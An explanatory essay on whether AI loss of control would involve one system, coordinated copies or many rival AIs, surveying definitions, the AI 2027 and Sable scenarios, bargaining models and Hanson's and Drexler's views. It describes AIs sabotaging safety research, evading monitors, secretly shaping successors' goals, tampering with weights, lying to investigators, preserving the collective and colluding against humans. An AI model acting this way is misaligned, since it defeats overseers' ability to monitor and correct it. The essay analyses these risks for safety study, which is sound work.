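# Centralized and distributed architectures in scenarios of AI loss of control

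## What "centralized" and "distributed" mean when control of AI is lost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical outcome in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some people who take this outcome seriously picture a centralized architecture, in which one system sets the goals and directs all the others. Others picture a distributed architecture, in which many copies of an AI, or many separate AIs, decide for themselves and coordinate loosely or not at all. The difference matters because switching off one machine is a reasonable plan against some of these arrangements and nearly useless against others.

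The words "one or more" leave the number of systems open, whereas many definitions refer to a single system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from legislation, expert statements and research papers. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal refers to "an artificial intelligence system" that departs from its instructions or subverts shutdown, and a RAND report on emergency preparedness refers to "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". The singular is probably only a drafting habit, but it leads readers to look for a single system at fault.

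Stix and colleagues also grade events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. Their mildest grade, deviation, covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though this may take a lot of resources, and strict loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* covers the strict grade and the bounded cases that take the most resources to contain. It excludes far milder cases, such as an agent that breaks a rule and loses its access the same afternoon.

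People can also lose control without any AI acting to take it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control themselves. Their chapter deals with the active kind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases. Its accidental cases include groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene, and automated competition that drains energy supplies or financial liquidity.

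In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining the control they lost. This definition covers a leaderless crowd of AIs, but it is broad enough that, by their own account, loss of control in this sense has been possible for a long time. A leaderless crowd also counts under the stricter definition, provided that people cannot undo what it does, or can do so only at extreme cost.

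### Models, copies and agents

A model is a trained AI, stored as a file of numbers called weights, which computers can run many times at once. Each running instance is a copy. Copies of one model share the same weights but receive different inputs and tasks, so they can reach different conclusions about the same thing.

An agent is a running model that takes actions with tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning. Software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, while further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Two agents with identical weights can therefore differ considerably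 in what they can do, for example if one has access to a bank account and the other to a search engine.

Several agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what one another does or knows. They may send each other messages directly, but a file they can all read and write is enough. The connection can be unplanned. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found few organisations deliberately connecting agents across business functions, but they note that assistants working for different employees of one firm may interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

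An agent that assigns work to other agents is a director. Some directors are designed for the role, as in coding tools where one agent starts several workers and gives each a piece of the job. Others become directors because the agents around them start deferring to them. The two kinds may behave identically, but an overseer knows in advance where to find a director only if it was designed to be one.

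### Four properties in one pair of words

The distinction between "centralized" and "distributed" combines four properties that can vary separately: how many goals the AIs pursue, how orders flow among them, where they run, and whether they share weights.

O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues count AIs by their goals. In a project for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, they mapped paths to uncontrollable AI and used "single AI" for any set of systems that optimize the same utility function, meaning the same ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A million copies spread over every continent are therefore one AI if they all work towards the same end. Programs with different ends count as separate AIs even if they run on the same laptop. This definition is useful for asking who ends up shaping the future, but it is harder to apply to existing systems because nobody can yet determine a language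 model's utility function from its weights. It is also unclear how to count copies of a model that are given conflicting tasks. If one copy is told to sell a house and another to buy it, they have the same dispositions but opposite aims. Whether they count as one AI or two depends on whether their shared dispositions or their opposing aims would prevail if they had the chance to act together.

Engineers usually use these terms to describe how orders flow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes each arrangement of agents as a set of links. In its centralized design, an orchestrator, or director, is linked to every worker, and the workers are not linked to each other. In the decentralized design, every agent is linked to every other. Independent agents only send their results to a common collection point. A hybrid has an orchestrator plus some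 links between workers. The paper also distinguishes communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering who does what. Agents may exchange messages without anything steering the group.

Peers can coordinate without a director. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents can bid for tasks, pass information from neighbour to neighbour, or reach agreement in small groups. They can also coordinate through stigmergy, in which one agent changes the shared environment and others respond to the change. For example, one agent might leave a half-finished program in a common folder, and another might find and complete it without any message passing between them. Many systems are neither fully centralized nor fully distributed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes hybrids in which a central planner sets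 the strategy and the agents below it choose how to carry it out. The degree of centralization then depends on how much the planner leaves for those agents to decide.

Location affects shutdown most directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too. It adds that spreading a system over many sites does not make it uncontrollable, since operators can build isolation and coordinated shutdown into the whole network. Location is also the property most likely to change during an escape. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to copy weights to new hardware among the capabilities that would let a system persist. An AI with that ability could start in one data centre and end up in several without any change to its goals or chain of command.

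Shared weights can make AIs act alike even if they don't communicate. Correlated behaviour is the tendency of AIs with the same or similar training to make the same choices and mistakes. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in a specification can recur identically in every agent built from it, which wouldn't happen among employees who think independently. From outside, a thousand copies that independently find the same forbidden shortcut look much like a conspiracy. Agents built on different developers' models should be less alike, but how much less is an empirical question, because developers may train on similar data with similar methods.

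The five arrangements below cover most of what people describe when they talk about losing control.

| Arrangement | Goals | Flow of orders | Location | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system in one data centre | One | No other agents to direct | One place | One set |
| One system directing many copies | One, set by the director | From the director to the copies | One place or many | Shared |
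| Loosely coordinated copies of one model | Similar dispositions, different tasks | Between peers | One place or many | Shared |
| Agents built on different developers' models | Usually several | Between peers, or from a director they come to accept | Usually many places | Different |
| Many AIs with no common plan | Many | None | Many places | Some shared, some different |

Only the top and bottom rows fit the everyday senses of "centralized" and "distributed". A system that directs copies of itself in twenty countries is centralized in its goals and orders but distributed in its location. Loosely coordinated copies of one model have no chain of command, yet a single training run shaped all of them. People who argue about "distributed AI" can easily talk past each other, because they may be making different claims that can both be true of the same group of agents. One may mean that no off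 switch would reach every machine, which is a claim about location, while another means that the AIs would work against each other, which is a claim about goals.

A group can also move from one row to another. Peers may acquire a director, and a director may lose control of agents that it can no longer check. O'Connell and colleagues propose that advanced AIs would all end up under a single goal wherever they started. This hypothesis is part of the case for fearing one system.

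### The number of companies is a separate matter

The number of companies or states that have advanced AI before control is lost does not determine how an escaped AI is organized.

Reid and colleagues distinguish the rules that bind AI agents from how the agents are linked. They sort deployments according to whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept a common framework, or no authority covers the whole. A single organisation can run its agents as a strict hierarchy or a loose crowd. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate formed a crowd after finding each other on a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent became a key coordinator.

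Conversely, agents built on rival companies' models could act as one if they all accepted the same director, or if they colluded, meaning that they cooperated in ways their overseers did not intend and would not approve. Competition between the companies would not by itself prevent collusion, which depends on whether the agents themselves compete.

Writers add to the confusion by using "unipolar" for both things. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls an outcome unipolar when one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control what happens next. *The Polarity Problem* uses the word for a future shaped by a single superintelligence. If one country won the race and ran its economy on millions of loosely coordinated agents, the world would be unipolar in the first sense, but it could be unipolar or multipolar in the second, depending on whether those agents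 count as one superintelligence or many.

### Where the labels come from

The vocabulary comes from international relations, where scholars call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power, according to a 2021 entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Some writers use "multipolar" more loosely for anything that is not unipolar.

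In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom stressed that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with goals of their own. It could form without a conqueror if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if everyone adopted a moral code that its followers enforced on each other. The original idea therefore concerns whether anything can challenge the decisions made at the top, regardless of how many machines make them.

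Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a chapter on multipolar scenarios as well as an account of the singleton. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. It adds that predicting the outcome of such a scenario also requires information about how the agents interact.

Later writers used the contrast to classify AI takeover scenarios. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven scenarios and found three variables enough to tell them apart: how suddenly AI capabilities jump, what goals the AIs pursue, and whether one AI takes over or many. They listed two further variables, how similar the AIs are and whether they cooperate or fight, but left both for other work. That was reasonable for telling scenarios apart, but it leaves out much of what is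 needed to judge how dangerous a given group of AIs is, because ten thousand copies of one model and ten thousand unrelated AIs both count as "many".

### What the disagreement turns on

There are three views of these arrangements. Some people think the danger comes from a single system, or from copies that act as one. Others expect many separate AIs to hold one another back. A third group warns that people can lose control to many AIs even if no AI leads the others.

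AI agents that divide a job among themselves spend time and computing power on exchanging messages and correcting misunderstandings. A central director may reduce this overhead or become a bottleneck.

The chance that at least one AI in a group defects, by refusing to take part, reporting to humans or working against the others, depends partly on how correlated the AIs' behaviour is. A plan that needs a thousand agents to keep silent looks fragile if each decides independently, but much less so if they tend to decide alike.

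In a centralized system, the director's orders pass through one point, where a monitor may be able to read them, but the peers in a distributed system may leave only scattered traces in files that look like ordinary work.

Which safeguards work depends on whether the arrangement is centralized or distributed. Removing a director does nothing to a group without one. A circuit breaker, which automatically halts or slows a system when a measured quantity passes a limit, doesn't need a leader to target, but someone has to choose the quantity before the trouble starts.

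## The view that the danger is one system, or copies that act as one

People who fear a single system expect one AI to gain so much power that nobody can stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called enough power for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with that advantage could make itself a singleton. Bostrom had written in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, good or bad, and that it might last forever. A bad one would have no rival to overtake it, invade it or set a better example.

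The argument that AI will lead to this outcome has four steps. A lead in capability compounds, because the leading AI helps build its successor. The leader can run a very large number of copies. The copies share goals because they share weights. They are therefore a single actor, however many machines they run on.

### How a lead compounds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the first step. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs gradually take over its research. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. By June its successor, Agent-3, has raised the pace to ten times what humans alone would manage, and in September Agent-4 raises it to fifty times, or about a year of ordinary progress every week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, which at that pace equals about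 eight years of ordinary research. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

When every company's AI is improving, the leader's relative advantage grows only if each doubling in capability comes faster than the last, or if the leader doubles faster than the follower. If every company's AI doubles in capability each month, a company two months ahead is four times as capable as its rival today and will still be four times as capable next year. O'Connell and colleagues expect the balance of power to shift rapidly towards whichever AI can improve fastest. Physical limits work against such a shift. Even in *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person, speed up progress only fiftyfold, because they have too few computers for their experiments. The leader must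 also turn its research advantage into power over the world before the follower reaches the same level.

### Why many copies might count as one actor

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers and resources if they coordinated.

Karnofsky based his estimate of the number of copies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about the computing power that human-level AI might require. He assumed that training the first such AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds). If the training had taken three months, the same computers could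 run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky chose the inputs to this estimate in 2022 to fit an AI arriving around 2036, and noted that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do the thinking of about 15 million people working at normal speed. That is a twentieth of Karnofsky's number, but still far more researchers than any company employs.

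The number of copies matters only if they are on the same side, and Karnofsky assumed that they would be. In his essay, he supposed that humans consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and he left the explanation of why this would happen for later. The essay therefore shows what a united population of AIs could do, but not that AIs would unite.

Those who expect copies to act as one usually argue that the copies have identical weights, so any goal that training instilled in one is present in all. A copy that knows its own goals therefore has good evidence about the goals of the others, whereas human conspirators have to find out who shares theirs and risk approaching an informer.

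However, identical weights guarantee only that copies have the same dispositions. Copies that each have the goal of increasing the number of laboratories in the world share a goal, but copies that each have the goal of getting the highest score on their own task are rivals, just as two equally selfish people are. Treating copies as a single actor therefore requires assuming that their goals concern the state of the world rather than the individual copy. Whether copies would in fact keep cooperating with one another is a separate, empirical question.

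### How Sable and Agent-4 are organized

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the most centralized version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As *Book Review* states it, their thesis is that superintelligence built with methods and in circumstances much like today's would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They illustrate this with a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic.

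Sable, the AI in the scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one mind running on many machines. It performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, according to passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 graphics processors for sixteen hours, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" rather than 200,000 people talking. Sable reasons mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and goes through more than a trillion of them during that run. If each vector equaled one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many.

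In the scenario recounted in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic gives Sable a set of mathematics problems. Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the problems and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own thinking. No part of Sable has to persuade another. After an hour, its reasoning has become so different from what Galvanic expected that the company's monitors can no longer reliably detect thoughts about escape.

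Sable also makes sure that later versions will share its goals. Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems to make training reinforce them. Later, Sable instances break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones Sable has chosen. Shared memory holds the main system together, but when Sable needs an expert in biomedicine, it builds a specialized version and damages that version's mind so that it will follow orders.

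Galvanic's best chance to intervene was before it ran a new training method on 200,000 processors without knowing what abilities would result. During the run, a rule to halt whenever monitors could no longer interpret Sable's reasoning might have stopped it within hours. Afterwards, the company could have compared Sable-mini's weights with a protected record of the weights it had produced.

80,000 Hours' video retelling of the story, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, replaces the single mind with many separate copies that reason in text. AI in Context explain that they wanted an AI closer to existing language models, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. The story then needs fewer new inventions, but it relies more on the copies agreeing with one another. They would also have to exchange messages, which a monitor might read.

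The AIs in *AI 2027* are organized more like a company. By June 2027, the copies of Agent-3 work in subdivisions with managers. OpenBrain trained them for this by giving a thousand copies a joint research task and scoring them on the result. By September, staff who say that "Agent-4 thinks" something mean the whole collective of 300,000 copies. No single copy controls the collective. The copies coordinate through a shared memory bank, which stores information as vectors that people cannot easily read.

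Kokotajlo and colleagues address the problem of selfish copies by giving individuals and the group different drives. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, which happens constantly in their ordinary work. The collective, like a human organization, tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, and it plans to do so by designing the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

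OpenBrain gets a warning when it finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disrupts their thinking, as if they had been using part of their ability for sabotage. Probes of their internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. The story then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company leaders and officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

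In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies of Agent-4 must write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything. Researchers isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them the same questions about its past research. At first, they all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers ask about details, the versions tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

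In this ending, the versions arrive at the same simple excuse without communicating, but they cannot maintain a detailed cover story. If real AIs behaved this way, shared weights would be enough for them to coordinate on simple policies, but complicated plots would require a communication channel, which people could cut. The events are fictional, so they show only what Kokotajlo and colleagues find plausible.

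### Why rival AIs might strike a bargain

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky extended the argument to AIs with different goals. He argued that several superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Humans could not join their agreements because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so could not tell which promises it would keep.

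The *AI 2027* ending in which humanity dies includes such a deal. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have different goals, but neither wants to fight the other. They persuade their governments to sign a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Officials believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it actually serves the two AIs. Both sides gradually replace their machines under inspection. An AI that broke the agreement partway through would have to fight both its rival and the part of its own infrastructure already running Consensus-1.

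*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario developed with the *AI 2027* team, starts from a closer race, with three American companies within a month of one another. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. China's leading AI then joins forces with it, and hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work together throughout the Chinese company. Later the pair bargain with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. They agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe, with three-quarters going to the two disloyal AIs and one quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Humans keep a share in this version because a powerful AI negotiates for them.

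For a bargain to work, each AI must expect to do better from its share than from a fight, and have reason to believe the others will keep their word. In the scenario, the best policy for each disloyal AI is to cooperate while that benefits it, then seize everything once it can. At first the AIs cooperate because neither could win alone. Their later deal depends on building a more powerful AI to enforce it. They must therefore be able to give a successor exactly the goals they agreed on and check each other's work, a problem their human developers had failed to solve. They also need time, because manufacturing the enforcer's chips takes most of a year, during which governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

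O'Connell and colleagues reject the possibility of a lasting bargain between AIs. They argue that humans benefit from cooperating because no person can acquire every skill, whereas an AI that keeps improving can learn anything a weaker AI knows. It would then have no reason to share power and would dominate its rivals instead of merging with them. Humans would be no safer, since one AI would still end up in charge. By this reasoning, bargains seem most likely while rivals are close enough in strength that a fight would seriously harm both.

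The two scenarios do not independently support the bargaining claim. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, as its commentary acknowledges. Its main writer tried endings without the device, or with a version that served many nations, and ran into problems each time. The writer was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

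### If no project gets far ahead

One objection is that no single project is likely to gain such a lead. Several companies were competing closely at the start of 2026, and some people expect power to stay spread among them.

Defenders of the one-actor view can reply that the case for treating copies as one actor depends only on their shared goals. If four companies each ran a million copies of their best model, the world would contain four million AIs but perhaps only four sets of goals. Karnofsky argued that a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of the AIs and those of humans.

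Karnofsky described how this might happen without one company pulling ahead. Businesses and governments use AIs throughout the economy, and the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. They then obtain a "headquarters" that is safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent the property and servers, or the AIs might secretly use a company's machines while appearing to do their jobs. They could also spread over several such sites, so an alliance with one purpose might have no single location to attack.

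This reply shows that a company's copies could act as one, but not that they would win. In the example, each group of a million copies still faces three others. To take over, a group would need a decisive lead, an agreement with its rivals, or rivals whose training had given them the same goals. In a close race, the one-system view depends heavily on the bargaining claim, which has the least evidence.

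### What would count against this view

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair for one part of the view. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well, apart from scattered incidents, until they can win, so we would learn little from a long period of calm.

The separate steps are easier to test. If AIs did most of the research at the leading companies and the followers still kept pace or caught up, that would be evidence against the claim that leads compound, but not against the claim that copies act as one.

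The strongest evidence against that claim would come from copies of one model that could communicate privately and believed nobody was watching. If they regularly reported one another's misconduct, or if copies with long separate memories developed lasting conflicts over what they wanted, a million copies would look much less like one actor. Experimenters could also test the bargaining claim by giving AIs from different developers a chance to make a deal at their overseers' expense. Repeated failures to agree would weaken the claim, though its defenders could answer that the AIs were not yet capable enough to verify each other's promises.

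## The view that many separate AIs would hold one another back

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single AI is likely to outgrow the rest of the world, and that the ordinary checks on powerful organisations should therefore work on AIs too. Others add that people should prefer a world of many AIs, because an AI that tried to seize power would then have to overcome its rivals as well as humanity. Both arguments require the AIs to be truly separate, because even a million copies with the same goal would not restrain one another.

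### Hanson's doubts about a runaway lead

Hanson set out his case in an online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "foom", a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he said the jump would take weeks or hours and leave that AI far smarter than anything else around.

Hanson compared this AI to an imaginary firm, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early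 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought this feedback explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. Leads grow when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They shrink when competitors need one another's products, share standards or can copy one another. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. Hanson attributed this wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

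In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson pointed out that firms, cities and nations are already smarter and more powerful than most individuals, yet people keep them largely under control without approving every action or knowing every motive. Victims can sue a harmful organisation, customers can leave it, and political coalitions can exclude it. Hanson saw no reason why these methods should fail with AIs unless one small system quickly became more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He accepted that safety might then depend on the system's initial design.

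### How a world of many AIs might be safer

One mechanism is that rivals detect and resist a grab for power. An AI that starts gathering computers and weapons threatens every other AI that needs the same resources. It might defeat any one of them, but not all of them together. Players of strategy games often gang up on the leader for this reason. The rivals don't need to care about people, as long as each prefers the present balance to another AI winning. An AI might even weaken a competitor by reporting its plot to humans.

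Another mechanism is that AIs with a stake in trade and law gain from preserving them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argued that people could live comfortably in a world they no longer ran if robots used the same law with humans as they used among themselves.

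It is unclear why powerful AIs would include humans in that law. In the calculation set out in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an AI at first glance gains from taking a person's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the person might produce with it. If the person produces almost nothing, only the cost of stealing protects them. Defenders of the legal argument can reply that theft has a further cost, because an AI that helps to rob the weak shows other AIs that the law will not protect them if they become weak. This deters theft best if AIs cannot easily agree on a rule that excludes only humans. Human history is discouraging here, since many societies have protected citizens' property while taking it from people they excluded.

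Finally, if there are many separate AIs, a flaw in one design does not make them all fail at once. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralized AI, warns that concentrating capability creates single points of failure. It also argues that one organisation would probably spend less on trying to break its own systems than an ecosystem would, making it easier for an AI to deceive. Having many AIs also lets developers learn from mistakes, because if the first advanced AI has bad goals but cannot take over, they can study what went wrong before building the next one.

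The essay's model for this kind of resilience is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Each component can reach only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one component gains little access to the others. Autonomous systems running seL4 withstood attack in a challenge held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This separation comes from deliberate design and mathematical proof. Simply running more AIs would not provide it, particularly if they shared passwords or weights.

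### Drexler's proposal of many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed separating AI systems by task. Under his "comprehensive AI services", many systems would each perform a service, such as translating text, designing a machine or developing new services. Together they could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent, but none would need broad goals of its own.

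Drexler expected AI tools to automate the separate steps of AI research, speeding up progress across a distributed system while people continued to guide it. In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, one agent rewrites its own mind. Drexler expected agents to be one kind of product among others, and progress not to depend on them.

The arrangement would also let developers use AIs to check one another. Drexler argued that people can easily disrupt collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts this part of his report, looks for conditions under which even the most selfish AI would lose by colluding. Suppose engineers ask several systems with different training to design a power station, ask others to find faults in the designs, and prevent them all from exchanging messages. A system that hid a dangerous fault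 would be relying on every reviewer to choose to hide it too.

Drexler acknowledged that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also called for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. Since 2019, developers have partly shifted to selling general-purpose agents, and one model often fills every role in a group. Customers have good reason to want general-purpose agents, because a job like running a business is hard to divide into bounded tasks in advance. An AI programmer and an AI reviewer perform separate services, but if they run on the same weights, the reviewer may well miss the programmer's mistakes.

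### When competition leaves one superintelligence or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two power-seeking AIs. The AI that emerges earlier attacks as soon as it can, and the later one defends itself as soon as it can, so the result depends on three lengths of time. An attack permanently disables its target unless the target has completed its defence, in which case the attack always fails.

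| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of a longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | How long after the first AI the second begins its development | Favours one superintelligence |
| Attack time | How long a developed AI needs to plan and carry out an attack | Favours several |
| Defence time | How long a developed AI needs to plan and carry out a defence | Favours one |

The first AI wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time. Development time doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. For example, if an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI has its defence ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the first AI completes its attack long before the second has finished developing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that, with a few days of uncertainty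 around each figure, the chance of a single superintelligence is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

The first AI wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both conditions are fairly likely. They therefore prefer a world with several superintelligences but give reasons to expect only one by default.

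Adding more AIs makes it more likely that several survive. An attacker must then defeat every rival, and has fewer resources to use against each. It may also be unsure whether it is in the lead. If it is behind, a rival could disable it while it is preparing its attack, so building a defence becomes more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend reinforcing this caution by making attackers lose more when an attack fails, and giving defenders a head start by automatically finding and repairing weaknesses in computer systems.

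Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would be safer than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats the others, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively because a long war between AIs could kill human bystanders.

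The comparison depends on each AI having an independent chance of being aligned. If they all come from one training method that either works or fails, there is still a 90% chance that humanity has no allies. Even with independent chances, the aligned tenth of the AIs might be too few to protect anyone if the rest worked together.

### Whether the leaders will stay close together

One reason to expect many AIs is that intelligence may bring diminishing returns. Language models need ever larger increases in computing power to reduce prediction error by the same amount. If self-improvement follows a similar pattern, each round will be harder than the last, and AIs that are behind will have time to catch up. This evidence is indirect because a small reduction in prediction error can bring a large gain in useful abilities, and because humans have done most of the research that produced past improvements.

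Hardware is another limit, because companies need months or years to obtain chips, electricity and data centres, however clever their AIs are. Training a new model can take three to six months, so a company with a three-month lead might complete only one round of improvement, or none, before its rival reached the point where the leader had started.

The gaps between leading AI developers look narrow. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. These public releases fit a future with several close competitors better than one with a single developer far ahead, although a company can keep its strongest model private.

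However, a gap of a few months is only reassuring if seizing power takes longer than that. In the polarity model, a follower three months behind loses if an attack takes a week. Taking over the world by earning money or winning elections would probably take years, which would give followers time to respond, but sabotaging a rival's training run through a cyberattack might take days.

Hardware limits may also preserve a lead, because a shortage of chips can slow the leader's rivals more than the leader. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips used to train and run AI, in May 2025, while China had 15%. Chatham House suggests that more countries may develop competitive AI if current trends continue, but judges that the United States and China remain firmly ahead. For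 now, a few powerful AI developers seem more likely than thousands of equal ones, and a small group can form a cartel more easily.

### Collusion, competition and attacks that nobody can stop

Yudkowsky claims that superintelligences would cooperate with one another and exclude humans, in which case they would not hold one another back. If twenty AIs would all gain more by cooperating than by fighting, the people who set them against one another should expect them to notice. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) offers a partial reply. It draws on economic research about agents, meaning people paid to act for someone else, and says this research had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome. A twelve-year-old monarch, for example, is not obviously worse off with more capable ministers. But Hanson also noted that agency problems get worse when agents can coordinate more easily,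 and Yudkowsky expects AIs to coordinate easily.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs cannot settle their conflicts by bargaining. They argue that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions if the stronger one would still gain by attacking afterwards. This would make conspiracies against humans unstable, but also truces among the AIs. The argument from law, by contrast, requires AIs that can make and keep agreements. Both arguments could hold if agreements depended on public courts and inspectors, which conspirators cannot use. They would be harder to combine once AIs could verify one another's code or build their own enforcer.

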